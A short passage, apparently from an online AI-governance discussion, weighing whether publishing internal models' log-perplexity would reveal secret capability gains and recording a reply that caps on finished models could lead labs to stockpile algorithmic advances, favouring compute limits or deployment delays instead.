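Publishing log-perplexity would still expose some secrets. Outsiders would learn about an internal model that predicted text unusually well. If a secret pretraining method had improved its predictions, they would see the improvement but not the method. They would not detect a method like the one behind o1, which works after pretraining. They might also miss a brain-like learner, since a system could learn new skills very quickly and still be bad at predicting the next line of OpenAI's code.

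Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected that a limit on finished models wouldn't stop companies from finding better algorithms. They could keep improving their methods in small experiments, store the results until the limit rose or the agreement collapsed, and then use them all at once. A limit on log-perplexity without any check on research could therefore leave companies with more withheld methods than they have now. Stein-Perlman would prefer limits on compute, or delays before companies may use new models.
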